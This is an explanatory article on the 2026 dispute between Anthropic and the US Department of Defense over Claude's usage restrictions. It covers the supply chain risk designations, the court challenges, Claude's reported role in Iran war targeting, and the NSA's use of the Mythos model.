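# Pete Hegseth's campaign against Anthropic, and whether it was failing

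## The dispute and what Gizmodo claimed in June 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is over who decides how the military may use a commercial AI model. Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude AI models. The department (also known as the Pentagon, and called the Department of War by the Trump administration and in court papers) wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a national security risk and bar military contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 5 June, with both cases still open, the technology news site Gizmodo argued in an article that Hegseth seemed to be losing.

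Hegseth made the decisions but left most of the negotiating to Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering and a former technology executive. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Michael traded emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### Claude in the Pentagon before the dispute

The two sides agree on most of the early history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company with a large military business, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Both partners already offered federally authorized services. Anthropic supplied a finished model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested themselves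 before anyone could use it in operations. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers, and defense contractors built Claude into their own products.

The Pentagon showed no sign of distrust in this period. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. By February 2026 Claude was the only model running in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

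All of this work was subject to a usage policy, a list of things a customer agrees not to do with the model. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two restrictions were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the military used a deployed model and had no technical means of stopping a use it disliked.

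### The two restrictions and the demand for all lawful purposes

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

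Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its restrictions on surveillance and weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law on surveillance has a gap. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of every American's life. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would still allow this. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, may one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models are not reliable enough to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work on the problem with the Pentagon, which had not accepted the offer. The weapons restriction was therefore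 a judgment about current technology that Anthropic could in principle revise.

The Pentagon's case does not require that it wanted to do either thing. Manson and Eastland's Bloomberg article, *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, quoted a senior defense official saying that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The Pentagon's case is that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a private supplier has no business adding its own limits. Someone would also have to interpret words like "mass" and "fully" while an operation is under way. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Judge Lin described the same exchange as an offer to permit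 exceptions. A military that plans around one model also has reason to worry about restrictions its supplier has not thought of yet. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at an appeals court hearing in May 2026.

A third view holds that the quarrel was unnecessary. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, called Anthropic's predicament a self-inflicted wound. He argued that the Pentagon cannot legally conduct domestic surveillance, so a contract for all lawful uses would already have excluded it, and that a warning about unready weapons belongs in something like a user manual. Amodei's example of purchased data answers the first point, because the practice he feared is legal. Albergotti's comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic's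 main rival, was stronger. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its later agreement for classified networks also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Altman described that agreement correctly, the Pentagon could accept the substance of the two restrictions, at least where it regarded them as restatements of existing law and policy. It would not accept a supplier imposing its own limits beyond those in law.

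### From the January memorandum to the ultimatum

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). It required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum did not name Anthropic. A few days later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he meant Anthropic. The only source for this is an unnamed person familiar with his thinking, though it fits what followed.

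The dispute worsened over the raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces had used Claude through Palantir. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic afterwards raised concerns about it with Palantir. Amodei denied this and told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude.

He and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth brought Michael and another under secretary, along with his deputy Steve Feinberg, his chief spokesperson and the department's general counsel. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said he had other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he said, he would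 designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. A senior defense official told Axios the aim would be to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs with no safeguards.

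Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated his company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. They contradict each other less than he suggested, because a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts could have grounds for both. But Hegseth used both threats to try to get Anthropic to sign, and by the undisputed account he said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or vulnerable to compromise, so it is hard to read the risk label as a finding about the product. Michael responded on social media by calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

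At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order that every federal agency immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X, accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal". That night Altman announced OpenAI's agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic promised to sue and told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from using Claude on work unrelated to the military.

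### The designations of early March

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security. It lets the government exclude the company's products from certain contracts, including those where the company is only a subcontractor. Congress wrote these powers to guard against sabotage and spying, and the Pentagon had never before publicly applied the designation to an American company.

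Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, in papers dated 3 March that reached the company the next day. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("section 3252"), a defense procurement law that covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, whose section 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers software and information technology services more broadly. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that Congress had in mind companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software maker, and Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications firm, and that a FASCSA designation can lead to exclusion across the federal government. FASCSA normally gives a company notice and 30 days to object, but Hegseth relied on an exception for urgent cases.

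Both laws require a risk of hostile interference with a system and a finding by the secretary that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Michael set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a say in operational decisions, and became "increasingly hostile" through the press while private talks continued. Two days later he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The judges who reviewed these events disagreed about whether the laws covered them.

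Because of the dual designation, Anthropic had to contest the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California and the FASCSA designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A win in one court left the other designation standing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Hegseth cancelled the $200 million agreement.

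The written orders were narrower than Hegseth's post, which had told contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the letter under section 3252 covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government took much the same position about FASCSA when it told the D.C. Circuit that contractors could not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts".

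### What Gizmodo claimed, and what it left out

Gizmodo's article of 5 June, *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, relies on three pieces of evidence. The first is a *Financial Times* report from that week that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, likely against China and Iran. Mythos is an Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, though the newspaper could not establish whether they helped with the operations. The second is Amodei's April meeting at the White House with the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported at the time. The third is a Reuters report, also published on 5 June, that the dispute was "showing signs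 of easing".

Gizmodo inferred from these that the campaign was going badly, though it said only that Hegseth "might be losing". It added that the portrayal of Anthropic as a unique threat "never made any sense", because the company had repeatedly shown it was willing to work with the military. Much of the rest of the article is about a proposal for the government to take a stake in OpenAI.

The NSA report is the best of this evidence because the NSA belongs to Hegseth's own department. The White House visit and the Reuters report are weaker because they concern people other than Hegseth. The full Reuters text, which GDN Online reprinted, was also more qualified than Gizmodo's use of it. Reuters described an easing "across parts of the U.S. government" and said tensions with the Pentagon had not entirely faded. The two sides had filed briefs against each other the day before. In late April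 the Army had simulated cyberattacks with executives from Google, OpenAI and other developers, and nobody from Anthropic took part.

Gizmodo mentioned that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk in March, but not that a label was still in force. The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation, which continued to block contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the judges sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case at the hearing on 19 May. Hegseth had not softened either. He called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April, Fortune (2026) reported, and he turned down the company's request to reconsider the designation, according to The American Bazaar. The Pentagon still had about three months of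 the 180 days for removing Claude, so nobody could yet know whether it would finish in time.

The article also left out the clearest defeat Hegseth had suffered by June, even though it supported Gizmodo's thesis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March stopped the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation while that lawsuit went on. Gizmodo also wrote that the Pentagon wanted Claude "without any restrictions", omitting the word "lawful", on which the Pentagon's argument depends.

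### Three aims and two questions

Whether Hegseth was losing depends on what he was trying to win. His post of 27 February is the best guide, since he wrote it for the public and declared it final. It contains three aims:

1. Anthropic should accept all lawful purposes. Hegseth wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".
2. Claude should leave military systems within six months. Anthropic would keep providing its services "for a period of no more than six months" while the department moved to a replacement.
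3. Military contractors should stop dealing with Anthropic. None of them, he wrote, "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

These three aims partly conflict. The Pentagon had asked for access since the fall, and expulsion and the contractor ban were penalties for not granting it. If Claude left every military system, Hegseth would carry out his threat but lose the model he had praised three days earlier. He could not fully achieve all three, and progress on one may mean he had given up on another. In its own legal papers, the Pentagon also never claimed a contractor ban as broad as the one in the post. A ban limited to defense contracts could succeed in court and still fall well short of what he announced.

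In its subheading, Gizmodo asked whether the government needs Anthropic more than it is willing to admit. The article treated this as nearly the same question as whether Hegseth was failing, and took signs of government demand for Anthropic's models as signs that he was. But the two questions could have different answers. The Pentagon might depend heavily on Claude and expel it anyway, accepting slower or worse work for a while. Or Hegseth might lose because the courts struck down the designations, even if the Pentagon replaced Claude with little trouble.

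An agency's use of Mythos is also only weak evidence that it needs the model, since another tool may be nearly as good. Stronger evidence would be what happened when officials tried to do without Anthropic's models, including how long a replacement took and how well it worked. In February, before the meeting with Amodei, an official told Axios, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them." At that point no other company's model ran on the classified systems, and OpenAI signed its agreement to supply one three days after the meeting.

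## Claude in the Iran war after the ban

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, within hours of Hegseth's order, and the US military used Claude in the attack. The Wall Street Journal first reported this. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who confirmed it and said the military was still using the model.

Trump's and Hegseth's orders both allowed for a six-month phase-out, though some news reports presented this use of Claude as defying the ban. Hegseth's post, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon's Claude Use in Iran*, called for "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". Anthropic did not object to the use. Amodei said after the ban that he still wanted to work with the Pentagon within his two restrictions, and Fortune (2026) reported him saying in early March that the two sides had discussed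 a "smooth transition" in case they could not agree.

### What a language model does inside Maven

Most accounts place Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by sorting through drone video. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the basic sequence in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*:

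1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw boxes around possible targets. Human analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
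4. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through drones and other sensors.

None of these steps needs a large language model. Palantir adds one through a separate layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst can type a question about the battlefield in ordinary English and get back relevant information and possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Users can have the model analyze uploaded documents or check the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Much of this comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how officers used it in Iran.

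People who know the system disagree about how much the language model adds. An official at the same agency, speaking anonymously for a book on Project Maven, said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argued that Claude is an add-on Maven could work without, because Maven was already combining data and assessing bomb damage before large language models existed. Its second reason, taken from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, is that Claude helps other modules work together, like a sophisticated interface, and does not recommend targets itself.

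Other reports seem to contradict this, but they describe Maven and Claude together. According to Responsible Statecraft, The Washington Post reported that Maven, powered by Claude, proposed hundreds of targets before the first attack, with coordinates and an order of priority. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders can have the combined system generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Neither report specifies which part produced the lists, so Defense One's account of Claude and the Post's account of the whole system could both be correct.

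### What the sources establish

According to the Journal, Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Firstpost noted that the Journal's sources asked to remain anonymous. The Post's sources did too. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carried the Post's report, attributed the account of Maven's targeting role to three people familiar with the system. Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day. Anonymous sources also told Manson and Eastland that Claude was working well and had become central to the campaign.

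Named officials said less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described at a Palantir conference how Maven takes a user from spotting a target to striking it. Neither mentioned Claude in the remarks that Klare quotes. Michael told CBS News that the department used Claude to synthesize documents and for logistics and supply chains, "among other tasks". The Pentagon did not answer the Post's questions about Maven's role in Iran, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

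Named officials confirm that the military used Maven and other AI tools against Iran, and that the Pentagon used Claude. The claim that Claude helped find targets in Iran rests on anonymous sources, but it is probably true, since several news organizations reported much the same thing and no one involved denied it. Exactly what Claude contributed is much less certain.

Even less is public about what Claude did in the January raid on Maduro, and CSIS does not specify which Palantir system was involved. But Claude's use in the raid shows that the military was already using it in live operations before Hegseth's ultimatum.

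### Why the military could not stop at once

The Pentagon had no substitute for Claude ready on 28 February. It keeps secret material on networks cut off from the public internet, where a model has to be installed and approved before anyone can use it. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to get a model onto these networks, and in February Claude still had no rival there. xAI and OpenAI had recently signed agreements for classified work, but their models were not yet ready to replace it. CBS News cited a Defense One report that replacing Claude could take three months or longer.

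Michael blamed the military's own planning. He said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that because classified systems take so much work to integrate with, "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily". He promised that the department would never again rely on one model. He told CNBC, as quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". Palantir said its software could work with many models, which would make the swap easier inside Maven. But Claude was used well beyond Maven. According to CBS News, the 6 March removal order from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare.

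Officials spoke more frankly about the model's quality when they were anonymous. The official who told Axios in February that the Pentagon needed Anthropic added, "The problem for these guys is they are that good." Another source told Axios that Claude was ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Manson and Eastland that Claude was "a good capability" and that removing it would be "painful for all involved".

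### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017, but the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

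The fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously for Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of smaller failures:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database.
- The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours.
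- Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence.
- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and none of their remaining staff reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. That fits the later account, in which people failed to update the database and others then trusted software to catch the failure.

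None of this shows whether Claude was involved. The officials blamed reliance on the AI in Maven, which includes computer-vision models and other algorithms as well as Claude. Manson and Chang asked Amodei about this in June for *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, and he said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that this kind of use did not violate the company's policies, because a human had made the final decision.

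Amodei was right that Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons does not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. It is less clear how much that approval is worth when planners are working through a thousand targets in a day. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. If they are right, the restriction would not have protected the children in Minab even if Anthropic had won its whole argument with the Pentagon.

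The strike is also awkward for the Pentagon's position. Michael had told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", but United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the investigation's findings until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

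### Transition or dependence

The military's continued use of Claude in March does not show whether the Pentagon could do without it, because a military that had planned a smooth six-month handover would also have been using Claude on the first day. Many observers nonetheless took the wartime use as a sign that the Pentagon could not do without it. Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026), for example, wrote that the use underscored how hard it was for the government to give Claude up.

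Events as the deadline approached would be better evidence of whether the Pentagon depended on Claude. If the Pentagon was merely phasing Claude out, use should have shrunk on schedule, with few exceptions. If it depended on Claude, officials would have had to extend the deadline, exempt their most important systems, accept noticeably worse work from the replacement, or offer Anthropic better terms.

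Davies's order let units keep Claude beyond six months for "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only Davies could approve an exemption, and a unit had to submit a plan for managing the risk. The clause shows that the Pentagon thought some work might depend on Claude, but a careful planner would have included one anyway. The number of exemptions she granted, and the systems they covered, would be far more informative.

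The deadline for dropping Claude also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first order pushed that to 2 September. A second order, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180 days and moved the date to 29 September. The Pentagon probably reissued the order for legal reasons, not because it depended on Claude. Judge Lin had blocked one of the designations a week earlier, and the two orders are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The whole delay came to about a month, and by 11 September the department was poised to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026).

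The evidence that the military depended on Claude is strong for the first weeks of the war and much weaker after that. It consists of the lack of another model on the classified networks and officials' statements about needing Claude. Losing Claude would not have stopped the campaign, since the older parts of Maven could run without a language model, but it could well have slowed the planning.

The military's use of Claude in the war is more damaging to the claim that Claude was a security risk. When Michael warned in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, the military was relying on it in one. Judge Lin said in her March ruling that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Albergotti 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). The Pentagon's best reply is that removing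 a working tool mid-campaign would have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few months, and the D.C. Circuit later treated the war as a reason to defer to the military. But that reply works only if Claude mattered to the campaign, which is close to what the anonymous official had told Axios in February.

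## The NSA's use of Mythos

The six-month phase-out explains why the military was still using Claude against Iran, but not why the NSA used Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, more than a month after Hegseth's order. The NSA, which is part of his department, began using a new Anthropic product when the rest of the department was supposed to be removing the ones it already had.

### What Mythos is and who could use it

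Anthropic described the first version, Mythos Preview, as a general-purpose language model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. It was especially good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers do not know about. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that Anthropic said the model could find and exploit them in every major operating system and web browser, and could let people without expertise create sophisticated attacks.

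A model that finds security flaws helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can use them to break in. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for a wide release. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access, mainly so they could defend their systems. Axios reported that about 40 organizations had the model in April, and that Anthropic had named only 12 of them.

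Glasswing's partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was extending access to around 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

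Anthropic also released two newer models of the same class that month. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Fable 5 was intended for general use and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of the cybersecurity safeguards removed and went only to vetted groups.

### What the NSA did with it

The NSA collects foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. It also looks for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, so it had obvious uses for Mythos in both attack and defense.

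On 19 April, Axios cited two sources as saying that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. One of them said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other organizations were using it to scan their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said the news agency could not immediately verify the story.

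The Financial Times report in early June, on which Gizmodo relied, described the half-dozen Anthropic engineers at the NSA as "forward-deployed", meaning that they worked on site to adapt a product to the customer's needs. It said they were guiding the agency's use of Mythos and customizing it for particular tasks. According to TechRepublic, the NSA had first tried the model on its own systems, then used it to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive operations. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

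The newspaper also could not establish whether the NSA had used Mythos in any live operation. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Gizmodo's claim of offensive operations "likely against China and Iran" was stronger than the reporting supported.

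Later reports supported part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from August, cites current and former officials who said that the NSA was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The agency was looking for potential weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks and testing the US military's defenses. Officials called this use "experimental", so the offensive work may not have gone beyond testing.

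The defensive results were also exaggerated. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a network to find its weak points before an enemy does. An official who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official did not say Mythos had exploited them. Still, its ability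 to find flaws that quickly gave the NSA a good reason to want the model.

### Who exempted the NSA

The NSA used Mythos while the Pentagon, its parent department, was telling courts that Anthropic endangered national security. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* explains this by saying that the ban did not cover the NSA's use, but it does not say who made the exception.

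The White House appears to have approved the NSA's continued use of Mythos. US officials told The New York Times in May that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had authorized the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article, says she did so to work around a shortage of computer chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires data centers with liquid cooling and a very large power supply. The classified networks did not have enough of these chips. Mythos ran more efficiently on them but could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not include the NSA.

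The officials did not name a legal basis for the exemption. Wiles may not have needed special authority, because a supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a company's products without requiring it to remove all of them. Before Mythos came out, Judge Lin had also blocked Trump's order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's own removal order remained, and the officials did not say whether Davies, who could approve exemptions from it, took part in the decision. The NSA's red teams had separate authority to use the model through Project Glasswing, according to the official whom Defense One cites.

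By this account, the White House let the NSA, an agency in Hegseth's department, use a model from a company he had banned. That was a setback for him and suggests that he did not fully control the campaign he had started, but it is weak evidence that he or his aides had decided they needed Anthropic after all.

The chip shortage also complicates Gizmodo's claim that the government needed Anthropic. Part of that need came from old hardware and a gap in OpenAI's contract, both of which were fixable. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for new chips, but Congress had not yet approved the money, and building the data centers would take time.

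Other evidence suggests that the NSA wanted Mythos for its quality. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. A recently departed senior official told the Times that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another former official said that "panic set in" when Anthropic announced the model so soon after the ban. These people may have had an interest in keeping the tool. But their testimony is better evidence of need than the military's use of Claude in Iran, because the NSA chose Mythos after the ban, whereas Claude was already installed.

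Anthropic's lead may not have lasted long. By the end of June, Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar cyber capabilities, Nextgov reported, and OpenAI had limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models after talking to government officials. Even if the NSA needed Mythos in April, it might not need it a year later.

### Michael's distinction between Mythos and Claude

Emil Michael defended the Pentagon's position on CNBC on 1 May. He said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that officials were dealing with across the government. The department had to make sure its networks were "hardened up", he said, because the model was particularly good at finding and patching vulnerabilities. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* quotes the remark at length.

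Michael had a reasonable point about urgency. If Mythos could find holes in military networks, so could the next model like it, whoever owned it. The department had to find those holes first, even if it disliked the supplier. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

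Trying out a tool is also different from depending on it. A commander who lost Claude in the middle of a campaign, the danger in Michael's March memorandum, would be in real trouble, while losing Mythos would mostly delay a team of testers. This defense is consistent with the description of the NSA's use as "experimental" and with the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of intelligence analysis and code writing while the NSA tested Mythos.

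Michael's argument on CNBC was about protecting American networks, but within about five weeks the Financial Times reported offensive work. His memorandum had also treated Anthropic as a hostile party, and a hostile supplier would be more dangerous inside the NSA, where its model was searching classified networks for weaknesses, than in software that summarizes documents. If the government took the memorandum's warning literally, it is hard to see why it let Anthropic's engineers in.

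Critics saw the government's position as inconsistent. Futurism wrote in *Myth or Mythos* that the White House seemed to want unfettered access to Mythos while keeping Anthropic on its blacklist. CEPA, a policy institute, called the NSA's use and the Pentagon's ban "a telling contradiction" in *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert at George Washington University Law School, cited the NSA's use in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* and said the designation had "never made sense". In her August ruling, Judge Lin also cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere.

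Michael defended the use of Mythos on television and did not say the White House had forced it on him. This weakens an otherwise fair reply the Pentagon could make, that the White House made the exception, so it shows little about what he and Hegseth believed.

The one interruption on record also came from the government, not Anthropic. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Mythos 5 for about two and a half weeks, and parts of the NSA lost access to it. According to Defense One's sources, some analysts learned on a Friday that they would be cut off, though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

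### Why the two restrictions did not block a deal

By late May, Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract to let the NSA keep using the company's products. Officials told the Times that it did not contain the "any lawful use" language the Pentagon had demanded. It would instead include a carve-out to ensure that the model was not used on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

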